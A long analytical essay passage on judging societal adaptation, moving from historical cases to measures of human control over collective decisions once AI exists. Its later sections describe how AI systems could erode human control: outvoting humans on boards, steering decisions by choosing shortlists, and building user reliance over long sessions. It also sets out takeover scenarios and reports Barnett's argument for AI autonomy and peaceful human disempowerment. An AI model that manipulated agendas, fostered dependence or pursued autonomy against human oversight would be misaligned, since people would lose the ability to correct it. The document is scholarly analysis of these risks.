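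Japan's output per head then nearly doubled, from $737 in 1870 to $1,387 in 1913, by Maddison's estimates in 1990 dollars. In China, where the Qing dynasty held on until 1912, it rose only from $530 to $552. Judged by institutional survival, China did better than Japan for more than forty years, despite its far slower growth in output.

The comparison does not prove that Japan grew because it abolished the domains, since China also went through a civil war that killed tens of millions of people, and Japan before 1868 already had busy markets and unusually high literacy. But a single currency, a national land tax and the freedom to enter any occupation were all hard to combine with 260 separate governments and a hereditary warrior class, so the old order probably stood in the way. The reformers did keep the emperor, who had held little power for centuries, and presented their revolution as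 a restoration of his rule. This familiar title helped people accept new rules, whereas Augustus used the old forms of the Senate to help people accept a new ruler.

### Whether people gain when a state lasts

An institution's survival is good for the people who live under it only if the institution itself is good for them. Slaves in the American South gained nothing from the fact that the laws that kept them enslaved lasted so long. Historians have also asked whether the Roman Empire's survival was good for the people who lived under it, and some of the evidence comes from the heights of skeletons.

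In 2005 the economic historians Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten collected about 9,500 height estimates from across Europe. They found that heights stagnated under the Roman emperors and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries, when the western empire was falling apart. Monica Giannecchini and Jacopo Moggi-Cecchi studied 1,021 skeletons from central Italy and found that people in the Roman period were shorter than those who lived there before or after. Kemp uses evidence of this kind in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse in which he calls states built on domination "Goliaths". According to a review in The Tyee (2025), Kemp holds that most subjects of such states were poor and badly fed, and that some collapses were almost peaceful, the main change being that there were no more tax collectors.

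The rise in height is probably real but has several possible causes. Some of the taller people were migrants from the north, whose ancestry may have made them taller, as with Europe's hunter-gatherers. Population also fell, partly because of plague, which left more land and livestock for each survivor, as the Black Death did later. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands. Other evidence points to a loss of comfort. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins showed that good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins disappeared from ordinary homes in much of the West, and that even cattle became smaller.

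One check is to look at a place where the empire survived. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* estimates how many more years a 20-year-old in that Greek city could expect to live. The figure was 24.4 years before Roman rule, 21.9 under Rome and 20.3 in the early Byzantine period, when the eastern empire still governed the city. These figures show no sign that the empire's survival made lives longer. But the figure dropped to 12.7 years after Byzantine rule ended, so the estimates don't suggest that people were better off without the empire either. They are based on bones from one city, and differences of a year or two between periods could easily be due to chance.

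Penguin, Kemp's publisher, summarises his larger argument as a claim that inequality, extractive institutions, corruption and over-expansion brought down these states "in every case". The MOROS database cannot support that claim because it records dates, not causes, and Kemp listed the causes of each ending as future work. The claim therefore has to rest on case histories. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) calls the book an ambitious grand narrative and says Kemp is aware that nearly everyone who lived in these millennia is missing from the historical record. That gap makes it hard to know how most people fared before or after a collapse.

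Archaeologists have tested the link between inequality and survival more directly, using settlements instead of states. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* (Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) compares how unequal the houses in each settlement were in size with how long people lived there without a break. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the houses are the same size and approaches 1 if a single house takes up nearly all the space. Average durations ranged from 14 years in one region to 2,177 in another, partly because archaeologists can date wooden houses to the year from tree rings but some stone tools only to within many centuries. The paper therefore compares each settlement with the average for its own region.

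Longer-lived settlements were slightly more unequal. Inequality does not seem to have simply built up with age, because settlements that were already old when their houses were measured were not more unequal. It also does not seem to have helped settlements last, because the more unequal ones did not survive longer after that point. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that neither longevity nor inequality causes the other. They think both come from size and complexity, because large centres could draw food and wealth from the villages around them, which kept the centres going in bad years and made some of their residents rich. Their data could not show whether the villages collapsed sooner as a result. If they did, counting long-lived cities as successes would ignore the harm to those villages.

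This conflicts with a simple reading of Kemp, in which inequality brings societies down, but it is not an argument for inequality. Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley were all large, long-lived cities with fairly equal housing. Earlier work cited by Lawrence and colleagues found that cities in ancient Mexico and Central America tended to last longer when their government was more collective. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (2025) also cites research in which settlements with more unequal political leadership lasted for slightly less time. How people shared power may have mattered more to survival than how they shared wealth, though all these relationships are weak.

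### Institutions that find and correct mistakes

Survival is most defensible as a measure of success for institutions that help a society detect and correct problems, such as courts, legislatures and statistics offices. A country that loses them may do well on every other measure for a while, but it will be slower to notice when it stops doing well.

Much of what historians know about death in British towns comes from the General Register Office, which began recording deaths in England and Wales in 1837. In 1848, Parliament allowed a national health board to impose a local board wherever these records showed more than 23 deaths per 1,000 people each year. The law was weak, but without the figures reformers could have answered ratepayers' objections only with their own impressions.

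Courts have sometimes corrected drift when legislators had no reason to. Tennessee did not redraw its legislative districts between 1901 and 1961, although its people were moving to the cities, and the legislators who could have redrawn them owed their seats to the old map. Judges could act because their jobs did not depend on the districts. In 1962 the US Supreme Court ruled that voters could challenge such districts in federal court, and within a few years nearly every state had redrawn its map.

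A working court can also protect an injustice. In 1857 the same court ruled that black Americans could not be citizens, and slavery ended only after a war. So the argument justifies preserving a society's ability to discover and reverse its mistakes, but not every old institution or every decision that a good one makes. Sometimes people have to abolish other institutions first, as in Japan.

It also applies only to survival in function. In 1937 a Soviet census counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than the government had expected, in large part because of the famine. Stalin suppressed the results, and the police shot several of the officials responsible. New managers took over the statistics office, held another census in 1939 and reported a more acceptable total. The office had survived in name and in rules, but it no longer worked for this purpose.

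To tell whether such an institution still works, a researcher can look for cases where it gave powerful people an answer they did not want and they had to accept it. For courts, the researcher might count the rulings against the government and check how many the government obeyed. A low count could mean that judges are afraid or that the government has been keeping to the law. If the count falls sharply while complaints against the government rise, the second explanation is less likely.

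## Human control over collective decisions

Human control over collective decisions requires that people can correct mistakes as well as discover them. The officials who ran the 1937 Soviet census found that millions of people were missing, but they had no power over the policies that had starved those people. Human control has no standard statistic, so anyone who wants to measure it has to begin by working out what it consists of.

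### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many writers warn about losing control to AI without defining control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that people can reach only by luck, such as winning the lottery, and events that would happen regardless, such as the sunrise. What is attainable changes over time. Landing on the moon, for example, was not a plausible goal until the twentieth century.

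Chin and colleagues argue that control has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals, and to change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
- They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, acting, and then sensing again.
- They need enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans. Ashby called this requisite variety. A heating system lacks it if it can't warm a room in a blizzard, or if it checks the temperature once a year.
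- The people and organisations that do the work must have goals that fit the overall one. A delivery company need not care that a driver wants to learn the guitar, but it has a problem if he wants to keep the parcels.

Cases from earlier chapters show how each requirement can fail.

| Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Changing goals | Opponents block any rise in a minimum wage that inflation has eroded |
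| Control loop | Stalin suppresses the 1937 census |
| Capacity | Fast-growing British towns have no administration able to build drains |
| Fitting goals | Tennessee's legislators owe their seats to an old map, so they do not redraw it |

Even humanity as a whole sometimes meets all four. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists found that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, the bans worked, and the layer is gradually recovering.

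People can also lose control without anything else gaining it. If courts receive more fake evidence than judges can check, people lose some of their control over justice, even though no machine runs the courts. Much of the writing on AI treats loss of control as a failure to restrain an AI system, which would leave out this kind of loss.

### Whose control, and at what level

Human control here means that humans rather than machines make a society's decisions. Political inclusion separately measures how people share power among themselves, since some people can have control while denying it to others. Slaveowners in the American South, for example, set goals and achieved them, partly by preventing the people they owned from doing the same.

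Control also exists at different levels. A delivery company decides which parcels go out today, and the driver decides when to change lanes. The company loses nothing that matters to it by leaving such decisions to him. It might do worse if it fixed every turn of his route, because he could not get round a closed road. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who can move a flock with a dog's help without controlling each sheep. Handing low-level decisions to machines may therefore leave people in control of what they care about, or even increase that control.

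It is hard to say who is in control of humanity as a whole, because it has no single government and its goals mostly emerge from what billions of people argue about, buy and copy. It is therefore easier to study specific decisions by specific groups.

### Counting decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring human control over collective decisions using social choice theory, which studies how to combine voters' conflicting preferences into one decision (*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, 2026). A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the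 minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a board of five decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so the board has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
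|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The humans can still decide alone when there are two AI members, but once there are three, the AI members can decide alone and the humans cannot. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, so the shift is visible only in who belongs to them.

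The humans lose much of their influence before that point. With two AI members on the board, the three humans can decide alone only if they all agree. If each is equally likely to vote either way, they agree a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, the two AI members decide the outcome if they vote together. Two human allies would have the same influence, but AI systems may be more likely to vote together, since many learn from overlapping data and make similar mistakes.

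The voting rule also affects which side can decide alone. If decisions needed four votes out of five, the humans would lose that ability when the second AI member joined, but the AI members would not gain it until there were four of them. With two or three AI members, neither side could make a decision without votes from the other.

Moon and Boudreaux call the replacement of human members by AI systems "AI enfranchisement". They also describe human disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of the decision. If the board shrinks from five people to three, two votes are enough to decide, and there are only three minimal coalitions. These coalitions still consist entirely of people, so the loss is visible only in their number and size.

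In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Any winning group must then include all of that coalition's members, so each of them has a veto and nobody else's vote matters. A board with one human member left would fit this description, and so would a king with absolute power. The end state therefore measures how concentrated power is, and whether humans have lost power depends on who is in the coalition.

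Kings have often lost such power, but Boudreaux, in an interview published as RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), gives three reasons why AI systems might not. They would have to agree to give the power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. These are predictions that do not follow from the mathematics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment when people can no longer replace the system, even if they remain alive and prosperous.

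Counting coalitions works best for a body with a list of members and a known voting rule. It is harder to apply to wages or the spread of a new machine, which nobody votes on. The list can also mislead, because humans can formally make every decision without properly reviewing what an AI tool suggested. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea ran a promotion with a slogan, reportedly suggested by a generative AI tool, that many people took as mocking the victims of a 1980 massacre of pro-democracy protesters. Chin and colleagues cite reports that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, that some signed off without opening the attachments, and that staff added the slogan later without sending it up for approval.

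### Power without a vote

Someone who chooses the options can control a decision without voting. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and count it as the third way AI could erode human agency. For example, if a board of five people can afford only a new building, more staff or lower prices, an AI that chooses which of these they vote on could control the decision.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
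|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Building | Staff | Prices |
| Two | Staff | Prices | Building |
| One | Prices | Building | Staff |

In a vote between the building and more staff, the building wins three to two. Staff beats prices four to one, and prices beats the building three to two. An AI system that prepares a shortlist of two can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing which option to leave out. The board still has its ten all-human coalitions, and every member votes sincerely. Preferences don't usually form a cycle like this, but even when one option would beat all the others, whoever writes the shortlist can leave it off. Boudreaux thinks the omission would be practically invisible, because people would not know about options they never saw.

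Agenda control is much older than computers. A small committee prepared the Roman Senate's business for Augustus and so controlled its agenda, but senators knew the committee existed and could guess what it wanted.

An adviser can also gain influence gradually. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who is always free to ignore an AI system's advice. The model tracks reliance, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice:

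next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the adviser's messages build it. If δ is 0.02 and η is 0.1, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice about 60% of the time after ten rounds, and eventually about 83% of the time. Whether an adviser gains by encouraging reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser rewarded for approval does best by simply answering if a session lasts fifteen rounds, but by building reliance if it lasts sixteen. A safety test with short sessions could therefore miss an adviser that builds reliance in longer ones.

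Oberman calls the equation a caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to think for themselves, and good advice may increase their control. For example, a driver might guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route.

### Empowerment and power as formal measures

Computer scientists have also tried to measure power without counting votes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start from the observation that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. It adds to what they could do. In information theory, empowerment is the most that an agent's actions can affect its future, as far as the agent can perceive the effects:

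empowerment = max I(A; S), over all p(a)

A is the agent's action and S is what it senses afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what the agent senses next. The formula uses the probabilities p(a) of choosing each action that make I(A; S) highest. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. For example, an agent that can reach eight distinguishable situations has 3 bits of empowerment, while an agent whose actions make no difference has zero.

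Empowerment does not refer to goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

POWER is how well the agent could do from here on, averaged over the goals it might have. In the formula, s is the agent's situation, and R is a possible goal, written as a reward for being in each situation. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and E is the average over many possible goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction at the front turns a long stream of rewards into an average per step.

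If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one place can expect ½. An agent that can choose which of two places to stay in can expect the larger of two random numbers, which is ⅔ on average. The table extends this to more places.

| Places the agent can move to and stay in | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.999 |

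Turner and colleagues used the measure to prove that, in many simple environments, an agent with most goals benefits from keeping its options open. They were studying AI systems that might seek power, but the same formula could in principle measure how much power a person has left.

Both measures can give strange results. A stranded hiker gains more empowerment from a lamp with a thousand colours than from a phone that can call four people. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an AI assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment can make this kind of mistake by offering wide influence over things irrelevant to the person's goals. POWER avoids this mistake only if the researcher averages over the right goals. Turner and colleagues note that even a dead end gets the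 highest possible score if the only goal is to be there, so a prisoner who wanted only to stay in his cell would count as very powerful.

Instead of averaging across goals, Oberman suggests counting one person as more powerful than another only if the first could do at least as well as the second whatever the goal. The comparison then doesn't depend on which goals are chosen, but many pairs of people can't be ranked, such as a rich person who is housebound and a poor person who can move around freely.

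Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use a measure from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham that is closer to Chin's idea of reliably achieving goals. Someone must first write a list of goals. The measure takes the probability that a person would attain each goal if they tried, raises each probability to a power greater than 1, adds the results, and takes the logarithm of the sum. With a power of 2, one certain goal adds 1 to the sum, while two goals with a 50% chance each add only ½ in total, so the measure rewards reliability. In simulations, the situation that scored best on this measure was often not the one that scored best on empowerment.

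Neither empowerment nor POWER measures whether people choose their own goals. If an AI system persuaded people to want whatever it was going to do anyway, both scores could stay the same. Both measures also describe a single agent, and adding up individual scores does not give a collective one. A thousand drivers may each be free to take any road and still be unable to prevent a traffic jam. The coalition model is the better starting point for measuring collective control, although it is of little help in judging whether a group can carry out its decisions.

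### Why the past cannot test human control against machine control

In every transition described so far, the decisive coalitions consisted of humans, although planters, mill owners, Soviet officials and samurai reformers had very different aims. When rulers consulted the gods, human priests reported the answers. Chin and colleagues write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history.

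Machines did take over some control loops. Watt's steam engines had a governor, a pair of spinning balls that reduced the steam supply when the engine ran too fast. The governor worked without human help, but an engineer chose the speed. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room at a temperature that somebody has set. Chin and colleagues argue that new tools of war used to change only what people could do, whereas AI also affects what they decide to do.

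Humans made the collective decisions in every past society, so all of those societies pass a test of human against machine control, including the ones that starved or enslaved people. The test therefore can't explain why some transitions went better than others. Suppose a historian collects 20 past transitions and judges that 12 went well. The success rate under human control is 60%, but the rate under machine control is undefined because there are no cases. Adding another 100 past transitions would make the first rate more precise but leave the second undefined.

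This weakens the second step of the argument from past adaptation, the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies in whatever allowed societies to adapt. Societies may have adapted because people remained in charge and could change course when something went wrong, or for other reasons, such as competition or cheap energy, that would work just as well with machines in charge. The historical record fits both explanations because people were in charge in every past case. Pessimists also lack historical evidence, since no society has handed its decisions to machines and suffered for it.

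Oil states show what can happen when rulers need their citizens less, but the rulers are still people. Companies have begun to hand work to AI, and sometimes they take it back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The quality of service later fell, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. This is evidence about delegation, but Klarna could reverse its decision because people still ran the company and it could hire other people, so the case provides little evidence about a society where neither is true.

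How well people controlled events has varied. Governments saved the ozone layer within a few decades of learning about the problem. In contrast, nobody seems to have chosen the loss of height that came with farming in Europe, and once farming had fed a much larger population, many people would have starved if they had gone back to hunting. Historians can compare cases like these to learn what makes human control effective, but not to learn what happens without it.

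### The objection that humanity never had control

The case of the first farmers suggests the objection that people have never controlled technology. "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have," writes the engineer Edward Lee (2021) in *Are We Losing Control?*. He finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd. He also rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology is the product of deliberate design. In his view, technology evolves, and engineers only supply the mutations. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that each fishing boat in Brittany is copied from another and that bad ones sink before anyone copies them, so the sea shapes the boats. Lee (2024), in *Are We In Control?*, adds that making every design decision ethical would give little assurance against bad outcomes.

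The political theorist Langdon Winner had made a related argument in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), which described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the technology they already have. If that is common, people may reliably achieve their goals only because the technology has shaped those goals. Winner challenges Chin's definition more directly than Lee does, because his argument concerns how people set goals as well as whether they achieve them.

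Chin and colleagues argue that observing a system, changing its conditions and seeing how it responds is very close to a control loop. If people refuse to call this control, they have no word for the difference between a society that can steer towards its goals and one that can't. The argument is a reply to some social theorists with a similar view, who say that nobody can command a complex system from outside and that people should try to work with its own logic instead. Lee concedes much of the argument. He says that even a supertanker can be redirected by gentle nudging, and recommends laws that nudge technology through incentives and penalties. A crew that reliably brings a supertanker into port by nudging it controls it in Chin's sense, and would lose that control if the nudges stopped working.

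Lee's account of how technology evolves also gives people a larger role than his conclusion suggests. He thinks teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did, because the company kept what teenagers used. Nobody planned the result, but it depended on what people chose. Similarly, factory cloth spread because people bought it. If AI systems came to do most of the choosing and buying, technology would still evolve, but what people want would have less effect on which technologies survived.

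Another objection is that states and firms are already non-human agents. Chin and colleagues treat a corporation as something that can set and pursue goals, such as profit, that none of its employees may share. If so, people have lived under artificial decision-makers for centuries, and the historical record does contain the variation it seemed to lack. Markets are even further from human decisions, since a fall in prices can ruin a handloom weaver without anyone deciding that it should.

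The usual reply is that these systems depended on people, who could refuse, leak, strike or do the job honestly when nobody wanted them to. The Soviet census officials produced an accurate count under a government that executed people for lesser offenses. The East India Company, a trading firm, governed much of India with an army of mostly Indian soldiers. Much of that army mutinied in 1857. British forces put down the revolt, but Parliament ended the Company's rule the next year.

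States and firms are poor substitutes for the missing cases because they all had people inside them, as the reply shows, but it does not establish that this was enough to make these institutions serve everyone else. After the mutiny, the Company's power passed to the British Crown, and Indians did not govern India for another 90 years. However, a company with AI systems as its clerks and soldiers would not have faced that mutiny unless somebody had designed the systems to refuse orders.

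## Whether control matters if people live well

A company with AI clerks and soldiers might never face a mutiny, but it might also govern well enough that its subjects had no reason to rebel. In a country where AI systems ran the ministries, courts, firms and laboratories well, people could be rich, healthy and safe. They would choose their meals, friends and hobbies, but nothing important would depend on their decisions. The country would score very well on output and life expectancy. Its parliament might still meet and every adult might still vote, but effective inclusion and human control would be close to zero. People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about whether the country has adapted to AI.

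### The case for calling it a success

On the welfare view, a society does well when its members live well, and control matters only if it improves their lives. Supporters of this view can point out that most people already decide very little. A voter in a country with 50 million voters almost never changes the result of an election. If AI systems took over and the schools and hospitals improved, that voter would lose very little influence and gain a good deal.

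*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) gives the fullest defence of a future in which humans lose their dominance. Matthew Barnett also gave a short version on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to a paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, the human share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, perhaps to a very low level, but AI systems do not attack people, impoverish them or take away all their rights. His precedent is the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance to industry. Many aristocrats invested in industry and prospered, and many who did not still lived well, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

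Figures for British landowners support him up to 1860. Their share of national income fell by more than half between 1770 and 1860, but total output at least quadrupled, so their rents were worth about 50% more by the end of the period.

Barnett also asks whose interests count. Industry was good for the millions who were not aristocrats, and a future run by AI might be good for the AI systems. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how far they satisfy the preferences of every being that has them, and he sees no reason to ignore a preference because it belongs to a non-biological mind. He asks readers to imagine parents who engineer a child to serve them and rewrite the child's wishes whenever they conflict with that duty. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks many researchers plan to treat AI in much the same way.

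A commenter, Guillaume Corlouer, replied that AI systems might think in sophisticated ways without being conscious. If so, their preferences might not matter in themselves, in which case people would have given up their influence for nobody's benefit. Counting the interests of AI systems also changes the question, because a future could be good overall even if humans did badly. Anyone asking whether human societies will adapt therefore has only the example of the aristocrats to rely on.

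Barnett's case for AI autonomy also fits poorly with the imagined country. Barnett (2025) notes in *AI welfare vs. AI rights* that a welfare approach often treats its beneficiaries as passive recipients of care, and he thinks sufficiently capable AI systems should have legal freedoms as well as protection from harm. If good care is not enough for them, it is hard to see why it would be enough for people. He could answer that peaceful disempowerment leaves people with their rights and property, so each person still runs their own life even though humanity no longer controls the world. His argument is therefore a better defence of losing collective control than of people having no important decisions to make.

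### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit denies that good treatment makes people free. He says one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may go years without an order or a beating, but he is still a slave, because he can live as he likes only while the master allows it. He also has reason to watch the master's moods and flatter him. In a later book, Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her have almost anything she wants, but everything she does depends on his permission.

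Pettit accepts power that is controlled by the people subject to it. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only at a day's notice. If she refuses to hand it over at once, she interferes with him, but on terms that he set and can change. Similarly, an AI system that drew up a country's whole budget would not be the citizens' master if they could change its instructions or replace it. The imagined country fails Pettit's test because its people can't do either.

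Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master will certainly never interfere with a slave, they think the slave lacks little in practice. Pettit answers that a slave could then become free by happening to have an owner who leaves him alone, or by flattering his owner well enough.

A more serious difficulty in applying Pettit's view to AI is that domination requires a dominating agent. A single ruling AI could be one, and so could the few people who owned it. But Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence to markets and bureaucracies that nobody may be directing. People could then be just as unable to change course, even though no agent dominates them.

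### Well-being and agency

In lectures published in 1985, the economist Amartya Sen drew a distinction that applies even when no one has a master. He separated a person's well-being from their agency, which is their ability to pursue whatever goals they have reason to value, including goals that do them no good. A walker close enough to save a drowning stranger has more agency than one too far away to help, even though the rescue would leave them cold and wet. People who could only receive benefits would have well-being but little agency.

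In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen also distinguished between seeing one's goals come about and playing a part in bringing them about. Someone who wants famines to end succeeds in the first sense no matter who ends them. People in the imagined country might have a great deal of this kind of success. Sen also thought it a mistake to equate freedom with direct control, since nobody in a complex society can control everything, and it matters whether those who do have control act as people would choose. On this view, an AI system that cured malaria because people wanted it cured would serve them as agents, while one that overruled them for their own good would serve only their well-being.

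Asking people whether they are content wouldn't settle whether control matters. Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often limit their desires to what seems possible, and people without influence might do the same. When someone on the forum LessWrong suggested that humans could come to welcome the rise of AI as they broadened their moral concern, another commenter asked why not "just modify your values to be happy with anything at all".

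### Welfare that someone else can withdraw

Someone can accept the welfare view and still want people to keep control, because welfare that depends on another party's goodwill can end if that goodwill is withdrawn. Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on this instrumental argument, and oil-rich dictatorships provide some support for it. They also value control for itself, writing that losing the ability to direct economic resources would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell.

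Some invented numbers show what control might be worth. Suppose that a society governed by people has a 1% chance each year of falling into a disaster, and that it takes five years on average to recover. Over a century, its people can expect about 95 good years. If AI systems govern with the same 1% risk but nobody can correct them when they fail, people can expect only about 63 good years, even though the two societies look equally well off in the first year.

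But people who keep control can use it badly, as Soviet leaders did in the famine of 1932–33, and AI systems might make fewer mistakes. In this example, AI government would match human government over a century if its yearly risk were about 0.1%, and over a thousand years if it were about 0.01%. The instrumental argument therefore allows handing over control, but only with evidence that the systems are extremely reliable. A few good decades would not be enough evidence, because even at a risk of 1% a year, there would be a 74% chance of 30 years without a disaster.

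### What protected the aristocrats

The aristocracy analogy comes from *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, in which the AI researcher Beren Millidge rejects the idea that humans could stay in charge of an AI economy by owning everything. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but they still lost their position. Growth came from factories and railways, which they understood less well than farms, and much of the profit went to newcomers. Owners also had less say over a business than the people who ran it.

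People can lose their share of an economy without becoming poorer. If an economy triples in each generation while the old owners' share halves, after seven generations they have less than 1% of the economy but 17 times their original wealth. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Millidge and Barnett both expect people to live better during such a transition, but they disagree, largely about what is worth keeping. Millidge thinks that humanity should prevent the transition if it wants to keep its power, by not letting independent AI populations emerge, while Barnett would let it happen.

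The comparison with aristocrats also relies too much on the ones who stayed rich. One commenter on Millidge's post remarked that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty, and wrote that people notice the royals who survived. Russia's landowners lost their estates in 1917 without compensation. Even in Britain, aristocrats could not protect their wealth indefinitely after losing power. The House of Lords rejected a budget with new land taxes in 1909 and lost its veto in 1911. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. Most people probably thought this was fair, and many titled families stayed rich, but by then those families could no longer block the increases.

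Several things protected British aristocrats for as long as they kept their wealth. Industry needed their land for mines, railways and houses. The newly rich owned property too, so they wanted courts that enforced everyone's property rights. Many of them also wanted titles and married into titled families. An aristocrat who lost everything could still work for a living.

Few of these protections would carry over to people whom nobody needs. Landowners might do well if AI systems needed land and energy, but tenants would have to outbid those systems. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rising prices for such resources could put even necessities out of reach, an outcome they call absolute disempowerment. Most people own far less than an aristocrat did, and AI would remove their option of working for a living.

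Shared property law is the most promising protection. Barnett argues that AI systems with legal freedoms could pursue their goals peacefully and would have reason to obey the law, whereas systems that people treated as tools would have reason to rebel. Lukas Finnveden doubts that AI systems would ever own much. He points out that commoners gained on aristocrats by earning wages, but people can copy AI workers until their pay barely covers the cost of running them. Barnett replies that early AI workers might earn more, since labour is still scarce compared with capital, and that rules might limit copying. If Finnveden is right, the wealth would stay with the humans who own AI, and everyone else would depend on them.

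Japan's samurai are a closer precedent than Britain's lords. Once conscripts had taken over the samurai's work, the new government bought out their stipends cheaply. It gave far better terms to the great lords, whose cooperation it wanted. Ordinary samurai could at least find other work, and some had weapons, though the revolt of 1877 failed. The British case shows that a group can lose influence and still prosper while it keeps its property, its legal rights and a way to earn, but it isn't evidence that people would prosper without those protections.

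### Who holds which view in 2026

In November 2026 this became a public dispute among AI developers and their critics, who call the proposal to let AI direct humanity's future "handover". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard handover as one of the better outcomes, often because the alternative they fear is extinction. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. His position is close to the welfare view, and the alignment condition is meant to answer the instrumental objection. Teslo also cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that goes further than Barnett, treating humans as an intermediary step towards their successors.

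Teslo herself objects that she can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most people would have consented to it, which is close to Pettit's complaint. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. In a TIME opinion article, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) warns that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

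Company leaders have mostly sided with human control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who described some surrender of decision-making as a common view inside Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding that view. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he ruled out giving up legitimate government or self-determination for efficiency or security. Taken literally, this means he values control in itself, since he would not trade it even for security. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta have also warned against handing society over or losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

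Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disputes Amodei's denial and argues that his writing suggests support for handover and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide with a vision of a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that Anthropic fully approved the slide and finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

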